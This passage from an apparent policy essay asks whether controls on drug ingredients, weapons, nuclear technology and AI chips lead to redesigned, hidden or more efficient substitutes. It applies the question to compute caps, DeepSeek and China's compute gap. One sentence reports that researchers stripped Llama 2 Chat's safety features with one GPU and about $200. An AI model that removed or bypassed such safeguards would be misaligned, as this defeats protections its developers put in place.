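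A team led by James Cunningham studied four American controls on chemicals used to make cocaine, using monthly records from 1987 to 2011. The controls of 1992 and 1995 had smaller effects than those of 1989 and 2006. After the 1989 control, the price of cocaine rose by 36%, purity fell by 4% and the amount police seized fell by 28%. The supply recovered in one to two years. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) recount in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* that American production and exports of a direct substitute for the controlled chemical surged in the early 2000s. A December 2006 rule extended the controls to the substitute. This time the price doubled, purity fell by 35%, and the supply had still not recovered when the data ended more than four years later.

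Colombia was destroying coca plants from 2006 to 2011, as the University of Florida's *Federal Law Regulating a Chemical Needed to Make Cocaine Helps Protect Mothers* (2017) acknowledges, so closing the gap left by the 1989 rule may not be why the 2006 rule lasted. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (2025) reviewed twelve of the Cunningham team's studies and criticised them for disregarding other explanations of sudden changes and for making premature assumptions about when a rule would take effect. The 2006 result is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests.

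In all these cases the drug became weaker during the shortage, the opposite of what a simple version of the iron law predicts. An AI company short of chips might similarly offer its customers a smaller model. However, purity is a poor counterpart to capability per FLOP. A better one would be the number of doses a producer gets from a kilogram of ingredients, which none of these studies measured. The most relevant clue is Petrova's report that dealers in Canada began replacing fentanyl with close chemical relatives during the shortage.

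### Who stayed in the trade

The Czech Republic has long had Europe's largest methamphetamine industry. In 2017, it had 264 of the 300 illegal laboratories that authorities found in the European Union. Most producers used to work on a small scale and got their main ingredient from local pharmacies. The government began to restrict those sales in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020) examined monthly records of arrests and hospital treatment for non-fatal poisonings from 2004 to 2016 in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*. They used a method that finds the dates of lasting changes from the data alone, because the rules tightened gradually.

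Petruželka and Barták found no reduction in arrests or poisonings. Organised groups and foreign nationals became more involved, larger laboratories appeared, and producers bought their ingredients in neighbouring countries. The researchers think the rules plausibly caused this shift. A change in police priorities in 2013 makes the later figures harder to interpret. Arrest records were also missing for 2009, the year the rules began to tighten, so the researchers had to estimate that year's arrests.

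The Czech case offers some support for the prohibition hypothesis, because the restriction seems to have favoured people better at evading it. The comparison is imperfect because the new laboratories were larger, and large laboratories can be easier to find. Still, the case suggests that chip controls could exclude universities and start-ups while well-funded companies and states find ways around them.

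### What made controls last

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls and enforcement actions, mostly American and mostly aimed at methamphetamine. They judged 14 effective, with benefits that lasted from a few months to seven years. The success rate varied with where in the supply chain the government acted.

| Target | Number studied | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
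| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| One company that was supplying producers illegally | 2 | 2 |

Two closures are too few to prove much, and in seven of the 26 studies there was a high risk that other events had affected the results. Still, the pattern fits the idea that controls work best where the trade depends on few suppliers. The Partnership to End Addiction's *Regulating Availability of Cocaine and Meth Ingredients Helped Reduce Drug Use* reports that methamphetamine use in the United States declined after one of the closures, that of a Mexican pharmaceutical company in 2007. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, since the most advanced chips depend on TSMC and ASML.

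When controls failed, it was often because producers could get ingredients elsewhere or didn't use what the rule covered. A 2005 American rule on chemical mixtures had no measurable effect on heroin, probably because few commercial mixtures contained the relevant ingredient. When Australia began tracking pharmacy sales, domestic methamphetamine production fell but arrests for possession did not, which suggests that imports filled the gap. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2024) concludes that such controls were probably worthwhile at first but became less effective in the long run as producers adapted. An AI developer that loses access to the best chips can use more chips of lower quality. It can also improve its algorithms so that it needs fewer chips, whereas a given quantity of a drug always requires some minimum amount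 of ingredients.

The fentanyl case shows that controls on drug ingredients can depend heavily on the country where the ingredients are made. Felbab-Brown explained in Brookings' *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis* that China cooperates on drug control with countries it has good relations with and refuses when relations sour. In October 2025, China agreed to restrict more fentanyl-related exports in return for lower American tariffs, according to War on the Rocks. Enforcement is also uneven within China. An employee of a chemical manufacturer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that sales of controlled chemicals continued, including to Mexico, and that "it's not much trouble to do that".

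To restrict advanced chips, the United States mainly needs the cooperation of friendly governments in Taiwan and the Netherlands. But China, the country it wants to deny them to, is trying to build its own chip industry, and drug traffickers have never had a government of that size working to replace their suppliers.

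## What weapons rules did to weapons

Weapons rules have restricted both governments and private buyers, and AI developers include both. Governments are much better than drug traffickers at paying for a substitute and keeping it secret. Gun laws, naval and missile treaties, the nuclear test ban and controls on nuclear technology all gave someone a reason to build something different. But some of the substitutes were easy to see, and the total number of weapons sometimes fell anyway.

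### A ban that left room for near-copies

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of new "assault weapons", meaning semiautomatic guns with military-style features, for ten years. A semiautomatic gun fires once for each pull of the trigger and reloads itself. The law covered 18 named models and any other semiautomatic with two or more listed features. It also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could still keep and sell guns and magazines that already existed.

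Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) studied the ban's effects for the US Justice Department's research institute in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*. The features listed in the ban had little to do with how the guns worked, so manufacturers left some off and kept selling nearly the same weapons. One company named its new pistol the AB-10, for "after ban". The Violence Policy Center, which campaigns for gun control, counted more than 40 gunmakers selling assault weapons while the ban was in force.

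Buyers took to the new rifles but not to the new pistols. Production of assault pistols and their legal successors fell by 80% between 1993–94 and 1996–97 and by another 35% by 1999–2000. It ended 87% below its starting level, while handgun production as a whole roughly halved. Production of AR-15-type rifles fell by 51% and then rose by 156%, ending about 25% above its 1993–94 level. All rifle production grew by 27% over the same years, so AR-15-type rifles had regained roughly their earlier share of rifle production by the end of the decade.

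The rule caused the redesign but did not make the guns harder to monitor. Dealers sold the new versions openly and with serial numbers, much as Nvidia openly sold China the chips it had designed to fit the export rules.

The effect on crime was small. Across six localities, the share of gun crimes that involved the banned weapons fell by between 17% and 72%, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. But these weapons had accounted for only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban. Guns with large magazines had accounted for 14–26% of gun crimes, and their use held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s in the four cities Koper and colleagues checked. The law exempted roughly 25 million existing magazines, and importers brought in another 4.7 million old ones by 2000. Koper and colleagues therefore could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence.

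The debate before the ban also added to the stock of exempt weapons. Production of AR-15-type rifles rose by 81% between 1990–91 and 1993–94, compared with 22% for all rifles. Assault rifle prices rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995, then fell back in 1996 once the extra supply had met demand. Koper and colleagues expected the same to happen if Congress discussed widening the ban. A government that spent two years debating a compute cap would likewise give developers a reason to buy chips early, unless the cap also covered chips already in use.

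### Guns without serial numbers

Home-made guns are better evidence for the prohibition hypothesis. In the late 2010s, American companies built a fast-growing business selling nearly complete guns as kits, many of which a buyer could finish in under half an hour. Federal law did not treat a kit as a firearm, so the buyer needed no background check and the gun had no serial number. People call these weapons "ghost guns" because the police cannot trace them to a purchaser.

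Home-made guns were especially common where other guns were hard to get. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, a study of police records from 2010 to 2021, estimates that they made up about 20% of the crime guns recovered in California in 2021, and describes them as especially prevalent in states with strict gun laws. Part of the increase may reflect enforcement of a 2019 state law that required owners to register such guns. California also supplied 55% of the home-made guns that police across the country reported from 2017 to 2021, although it has about 12% of the US population.

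In August 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) began treating nearly complete kits as firearms. People could still buy a kit and finish it at home, but the maker had to give it a serial number and the seller had to run a background check. The table combines national figures from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* with California's count, as reported in Campus Safety Magazine's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?* ATF's total includes conversion devices, which make a semiautomatic gun fire automatically, and the fourth column subtracts them.

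| Year | ATF total | Conversion devices | ATF total without them | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 | 1,572 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 | 5,490 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 | 10,877 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 | 10,098 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 | 8,340 |

The national total grew by 41% in 2022 and 1% in 2023. Without conversion devices, it fell by about 11% in 2023. That figure is approximate because ATF's separate breakdown by weapon type shows fewer such devices. The true fall may have been larger, since police were still learning to recognise home-made guns and report them to ATF.

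Conversion devices are an example of a product getting stronger under a ban, but as with fentanyl, the ban doesn't explain the timing well. Americans have needed a federal permit to own a machine gun since 1934, and the devices multiplied almost ninety years later.

California's figures help show what the rules did. The Trace (2024), a news organisation that covers gun violence, found that ghost guns accounted for nearly all of the state's increase in crime guns in 2020 and 2021 and for most of the later decrease. Recoveries of ordinary guns stayed fairly level throughout. A general fall in crime should have reduced recoveries of both kinds, and a switch to ordinary guns should have increased recoveries of those. The federal rule was not the only cause of the decrease, because California passed its own restrictions and local governments sued the companies that sold the kits. San Diego County,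 which did both, recorded a 39% drop in recoveries in 2024, according to the Times of San Diego (2025).

The trade was also unusually easy to disrupt. One company, Polymer80, made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police found at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021. It had effectively closed by 2024, after lawsuits and the new rule destroyed much of its market. As with the methamphetamine ingredients, a control worked well where most of the supply came from one company.

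Lawyers have challenged the rule ever since. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in March 2025, finding that existing gun law gave ATF the power to issue it. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that parts of it violate the constitutional right to bear arms, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that the order protects the company Defense Distributed and all current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. If many people join, the exemption could become wide. If untraceable kits then returned, that would be further evidence that the rule had been holding them back.

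### Printed guns

The rule did much less about 3D-printed guns, because there is no kit maker to regulate. A retired ATF agent told The Trace that the rule had clearly affected some kinds of ghost gun but not all. Printed guns were still less common than kit guns, though ATF says police have been finding them more often. National figures are a poor guide to how quickly printed guns spread, because ATF improved its system for recording them only in August 2024.

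New York City may show what remains after a successful rule. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that police there had seized 304 ghost guns by 10 August 2024, 168 by the same date in 2025 and 199 in 2026. The police department said it was still seeing more printed guns. Part of the trade therefore seems to have moved to a form with no large supplier, but total seizures in 2026 were still about a third below their 2024 level.

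Printed guns can also be harder to detect physically. In 2021, investigators in Wisconsin seized a working plastic pistol that did not set off a certified airport metal detector, the first such seizure on record. They had found its maker because he was selling guns and trading them for drugs. A maker who sells guns has to deal with buyers, any of whom may lead the police to him. The same should be true of a covert AI developer that sells a product, but not of one that keeps its model for its own use.

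Countries with stricter gun laws than the United States give a better test of whether scarcity pushes people to new technology. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, a 2024 study of media and police reports from around the world, reports that home-made guns are a growing part of the supply to criminals and armed groups, but that factory-made guns generally still outnumber them. In Europe, one of the main sources of illegal guns is alarm pistols, made to fire blanks, that criminals convert to fire bullets. Blacksmiths in Pakistan, the Philippines and West Africa had been making guns by hand for decades before anyone could print one. People who could not buy an ordinary gun mostly had older substitutes to turn to, as drinkers and drug users did.

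Overall, American authorities seem to be tracing guns at least as well as before. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* reports that the agency identified the buyer in 77% of the traces that police requested from 2017 to 2021. In *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, Asher (2026) calculated that the success rate, by a similar measure, passed 80% in 2025 for the first time in data going back to 2012. ATF cautions that police do not choose guns for tracing at random, so the improvement may not hold for all guns that criminals use.

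### Warships and missiles

Treaties between states show redesign more clearly, because the signatories knew exactly what they had left out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total weight of each navy's battleships at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. It set no total for cruisers, which are smaller warships, but limited each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Most earlier cruisers had been smaller than that. Navies now built them up to both limits and competed in cruisers instead of battleships.

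The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers as well, with separate totals for ships with eight-inch guns and ships with smaller ones. Japan and the United States then designed large cruisers with fifteen guns of about six inches. The treaty also exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan loaded so many weapons onto its small torpedo boats that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

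Each of these substitutions closely followed the treaty's wording, so there is little doubt that the treaty caused them. But a cruiser is about as hard to hide as a battleship. Foreign observers could count the ships, though some Japanese cruisers were heavier than Japan declared. The main restriction also held while the treaties lasted, and neither the United States nor Japan began another battleship until 1937. Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, but only after it had left the treaty system, so this is weak evidence that restrictions cause secrecy.

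The 1972 missile agreement is a closer parallel to the problem of algorithmic efficiency. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their launchers, the silos and submarine tubes for long-range missiles, because they could count them using satellites and other remote methods. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted more and more missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. When the United States replaced a one-warhead missile with a Minuteman III, which could carry three, the silo still counted as one launcher. Over the next decade, both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads.

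The United States began deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, before the agreement, and had developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. At most, the limit on launchers made this existing technology more attractive. A compute cap would most likely have the same effect on efficient algorithms.

Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, just as a chip count does not show how good a developer's algorithms are. Negotiators first addressed this with a counting rule in a second agreement, signed in 1979, which counted every missile of a given type as carrying the most warheads its owner had tested on that type. The 1991 START treaty also let each side inspect the other's missiles and count the warheads. An equivalent counting rule for AI would assume that every large cluster runs the best known algorithms. It would overestimate many developers'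 algorithms and still miss a better one that a company had kept secret.

### Nuclear tests move underground

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and American officials doubted that instruments alone could tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Their testing then moved underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

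This treaty is the clearest case of a rule moving an activity into a form that was harder to observe. An atmospheric test scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect and analyse, whereas a contained underground test leaves outsiders with little more than its vibrations. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its main purposes, but it did much less to limit the development of weapons.

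Monitoring eventually improved. Governments paid for more and better earthquake detectors, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Sastry and colleagues cite this Joint Verification Experiment as proof that seismic detection was feasible, and suggest similar trials for methods of monitoring compute. By 2006 an international network could detect North Korea's first test, which was small for a nuclear weapon. But the 1988 experiment came 25 years after the treaty, and the superpowers had used those years to test several new generations of warheads.

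An underground explosion always shakes the ground, so scientists knew what to measure and could build better instruments for it. A data centre always draws power and gives off heat, which monitors can look for in a similar way. But a better algorithm has no physical effect of its own that an outsider could learn to detect.

### Smaller enrichment plants

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The first large American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. One plant, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered more than 40 acres. Gas centrifuges, which later replaced diffusion, use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of enrichment and fit into much smaller buildings.

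Centrifuges were more efficient, but also smaller and easier to hide. For monitors, that is the outcome the prohibition hypothesis predicts for AI. Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz became public only in 2002, when an exile group revealed it. North Korea surprised outside experts in 2010 by showing visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges. But Western intelligence agencies found Iran's second plant, at Fordow, before it was operating, and the American, British and French leaders announced it in 2009.

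However, the switch from diffusion to centrifuges happened mainly because centrifuges are much cheaper to run, not because of controls on nuclear supplies. The Soviet Union and a European consortium adopted them for that reason. The United States, which was legally free to use diffusion, closed its last diffusion plant in 2013. A state with a secret programme had a further reason to prefer centrifuges, but it was choosing a technology that others had already developed.

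In 2014, the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp used the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries to argue that many states could build simple centrifuges with their own engineers and ordinary industrial tools. Kemp concluded that supply controls would matter less over time, and a government's reasons for wanting or not wanting a bomb would matter more. The political scientist Lisa Koch argued in 2019 that such controls had nevertheless frustrated and delayed weapons programmes, including some that they did not stop. The two findings are compatible, because a state may be able to build a centrifuge without foreign help and still take years longer than it would with imported parts.

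Delay can be valuable in itself, because governments change their minds. Several countries, including Sweden and South Korea, explored nuclear weapons and later stopped pursuing them.

The strongest evidence that pressure can create a covert programme comes from Iraq. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and international inspectors visited. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that before the strike Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option but had no dedicated weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein secretly started one and gave it far more money and staff than Iraq's nuclear work had received before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger effort than outsiders had suspected.

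The strike also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, and Iraq had not built a bomb by 1991. It chose, among other enrichment methods, an electromagnetic process that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because it was so inefficient. Iraq could pursue it largely unnoticed because hardly anyone expected a modern state to use it. The substitute was worse than the original by almost every measure except secrecy. That counts against any version of the iron law in which the hidden product must also be more efficient, and it suggests that monitors of AI should not look only for the best methods.

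One country's reaction to air strikes proves little about the effects of supply controls or how companies would respond to a compute threshold. The case is more relevant to proposals to enforce an international cap by force, because a government that expects an attack on its declared data centres has a strong reason to build undeclared ones.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Sastry and colleagues compared AI chips with uranium, which they treated as an encouraging precedent. Miners extract uranium ore and process it into a powder called yellowcake, which a plant then enriches for use in a reactor or a bomb. Manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor at several points.

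Governments track uranium largely by recording who holds it, where it goes and what happens to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects sites and monitors some of them remotely. A similar system for AI would give each chip an identity number and follow it from the factory to a data centre.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge one flaw in comparing chips to uranium. Uranium is the material a plant processes, whereas a chip is the machine that does the processing. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. This makes accounting harder. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how much uranium went in and came out, and ask about any that is missing. A training run consumes electricity and leaves behind a file, so inspectors have to establish what the machines were doing.

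Chips are also harder to follow in transit because they are not radioactive. Border guards can use radiation detectors to look for nuclear material, and inspectors can check a country's declarations against the radiation from its uranium. Nothing similar distinguishes a smuggled AI chip from other electronics. Once someone has assembled enough chips to train a frontier model, however, the site is easier to detect than a small centrifuge plant because it uses far more electricity.

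Chip controls have a clearer advantage in the supply chain. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules, restrict certain goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of these goods, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Kemp's argument about centrifuges also does not apply easily to chips. A simple centrifuge is 1950s technology that many countries can now copy, but each new generation of chips has been harder to manufacture than the last.

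Enrichment is also better evidence of purpose than compute is. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons use about 90%, so a country that goes far beyond 5% needs to explain why. A training run of 10^26 FLOP might produce an ordinary chatbot or a model that can help design a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues accept that capable models have a wider range of uses than enriched uranium.

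Physics sets a minimum quantity of enriched uranium for a bomb, and better centrifuges make that quantity cheaper to produce but don't reduce it. In AI, chips get cheaper and the number of operations needed for a given capability also falls. Inspectors can use a country's enrichment capacity to estimate its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could produce enough material for one weapon. A similar estimate for AI would go out of date within months if compute needs fell threefold a year, the rate assumed in drafting the treaty to halt superintelligence.

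Sastry and colleagues see the release of model weights as another significant limit on the analogy. Citing Kemp among others, they note that knowing how a nuclear weapon works has often not been enough to build one, but anyone who has a model's weights can skip the training that required all the chips. They cite researchers who used one graphics chip and about $200 to remove the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. The theft or publication of a frontier model's weights would undo years of successful chip accounting for that model, and no theft of a weapon design has had a similar effect.

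The nuclear record is good but hard to interpret. Sastry and colleagues note that no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon in nearly 80 years and that few states have acquired one, though North Korea did so partly through illegal supply networks. They think the controls "likely deserve some credit". Governments assembled these controls over decades, mostly after crises, and still argue about them. Some credit also belongs to alliances and to the many governments that never wanted a bomb. Nuclear inspectors spend most of their time in countries that are not trying to build a bomb, whereas a compute cap would have to restrain companies that are all trying to build a more capable model.

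## Does scarce compute produce more efficient algorithms?

People who lost access to alcohol, drugs or weapons mostly turned to something that already existed. The claim about chips is stronger, namely that developers who are short of them will invent better methods, or at least perfect them sooner. The usual example is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, which did about as well as leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rule.

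### Where DeepSeek's savings came from

V3's largest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into smaller parts, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion weights that performed about as well as V3 or worse. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama, eleven times DeepSeek's 2.788 million. Llama also uses eleven times as many weights for each token, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. V3's mixture-of-experts design could therefore account for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

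That design is much older than the export controls. Researchers proposed it in 1991, and Google had used it in language models by 2017. DeepSeek improved it by using more specialised experts. One of DeepSeek's earlier models matched a dense Llama 2 model while using 40% of the compute.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory that V3 needs to generate text. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. With long texts, this record can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. DeepSeek introduced this method in 2024, but a Google researcher had addressed the same problem in 2019 by making parts of the model share one record. In one test, sharing the record cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Both methods mainly make a model cheaper to run, not to train.

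The third saving was low-precision arithmetic. Most developers stored each number in 16 bits during training, while DeepSeek used 8 bits for much of the work. 8-bit numbers take half the memory and let the chip do about twice as many operations per second. Rounding errors can build up, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. Nvidia had announced 8-bit arithmetic as a feature of the H100 in March 2022, about six months before the first controls.

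*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3's training and attributes five of them to DeepSeek. That share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work.

The export rule most clearly affected how V3's chips communicated. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, the H800 was essentially an H100 with lower bandwidth, so it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data. A company with H100s would have gained less from this work, so the rule probably did cause it. But the work made up for slower communication that the rule had itself caused. It reduced the time the chips spent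 waiting without reducing the number of operations V3 needed.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. As Gregory Allen told Congress, that covers only the final, successful run and not the hundreds of experiments before it. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

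The figure is believable for what it covers, without assuming that DeepSeek used secret chips for this run. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, using the rule of six operations per active weight per token. To do that in the reported time, each H800 had to average about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

The missing experiments matter more because companies use them to find efficient methods. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. So repeating DeepSeek's final run with all the methods already worked out would cost roughly $5.6 million, but discovering those methods cost more.

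### China's compute in late 2026

By late 2026, DeepSeek was one of several Chinese developers with prominent models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points to Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a more recent example. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, published in August, examined whether Meituan's claim was technically plausible. It also examined leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's hardware.

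Chinese developers still want foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. The United States has kept changing which chips they can buy. The H20 followed the H800, but the United States then began requiring a licence for the H20, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. The much faster H200 would make a bigger difference. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

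Estimates of the overall compute gap between the US and China are fairly similar. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American advantage at about nine to one in October. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, put it at roughly seven to one in November. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, though Nvidia sells worldwide.

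Individual sites show the same gap. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that its working chips equal about 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today.

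The controls explain only part of the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese laboratories would therefore face some pressure to economise even without export controls. The French company Mistral, which faced no American chip ban but had far less money than OpenAI or Google, released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a year before V3.

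### How much capability China gets per FLOP

Wang thinks American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, and Brookings says Chinese models trail by several months or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that the lag may reach nine months. This lag seems short for a country with a seventh to a ninth of the compute, so Chinese developers may be getting more capability from each FLOP.

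Chinese developers seem to get between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much from each FLOP as the leaders do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If better algorithms also cut compute needs threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, and the Chinese developers' lag of six to nine months corresponds to a factor of 3.5 to 6.6. With equally good algorithms, they should trail by the full compute gap, a factor of seven to nine. Dividing the compute gap by the effective compute gap gives the range of 1.1 to 2.6.

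This figure is crude because national totals include the compute that runs models for customers, and a company can concentrate more than its share on one training run. The growth rates also come from earlier years. If the frontier has been moving faster in 2026, a six-month lag means a larger gap in effective compute, and the Chinese advantage could disappear.

Even if the Chinese advantage is real, it might not come from better algorithms. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The new model then seems to have needed little compute because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted. Epoch AI guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, which could account for the whole advantage.

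DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, and the results show what a student model can and cannot learn this way. The table gives the models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
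| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student kept most of the teacher's mathematics skill but lost more than half of its score in science. A comparison based mainly on mathematics would therefore make distilled models look more efficient than they are across a wider range of tasks.

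American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic, one of the accusers, wants the US government to stop the practice and tighten chip controls. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has a commercial interest in both measures.

An estimate of China's compute that missed smuggled and other restricted chips would make its developers look much more efficient than they are. Nanos, Patel and Sherman write in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If they were all H100s, that would be around a million chips. By comparison, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

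### Can efficiency make up for ten times less compute?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI pointed out that a more efficient method helps companies with less compute catch up only if it helps them more than it helps their richer rivals.

Companies with little compute have one advantage in inventing new methods, because they risk less on an experiment than a company whose training runs are ten times larger. But richer companies can pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Epoch AI also notes that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed many of the most important advances, including transformer-based language models and models trained to reason at length.

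Poorer companies can copy methods that richer ones develop. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less compute. But copying also helps richer companies, particularly when other developers publish their methods. It also takes time. A company that learns a method on the day a rival releases a model still needs perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival makes further progress.

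Epoch AI concluded that distillation narrows a tenfold gap but probably does not close it, and that neither invention nor copying favours the side with less compute by much. On this analysis, scarcity mostly makes developers better at following others' advances. Epoch AI said that the evidence was limited and that a large breakthrough could change the answer.

### How much compute discovery takes

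RAND argued that a chip shortage slows the search for better algorithms because researchers can run fewer experiments. Barnett's study is the most direct test of that argument. It covers 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including the 17 in V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments published in the paper that introduced it and estimated the combined speed of the chips. Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have stayed within various compute caps.

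Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the 36 innovations. A limit on total FLOP equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half. The inventors of the transformer used eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, which divides a training run's memory among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

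Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China, which already had enough hardware for this kind of research. This suggests that the controls made little difference in either direction, which counts against RAND's argument but does not support the claim that scarcity speeds up discovery.

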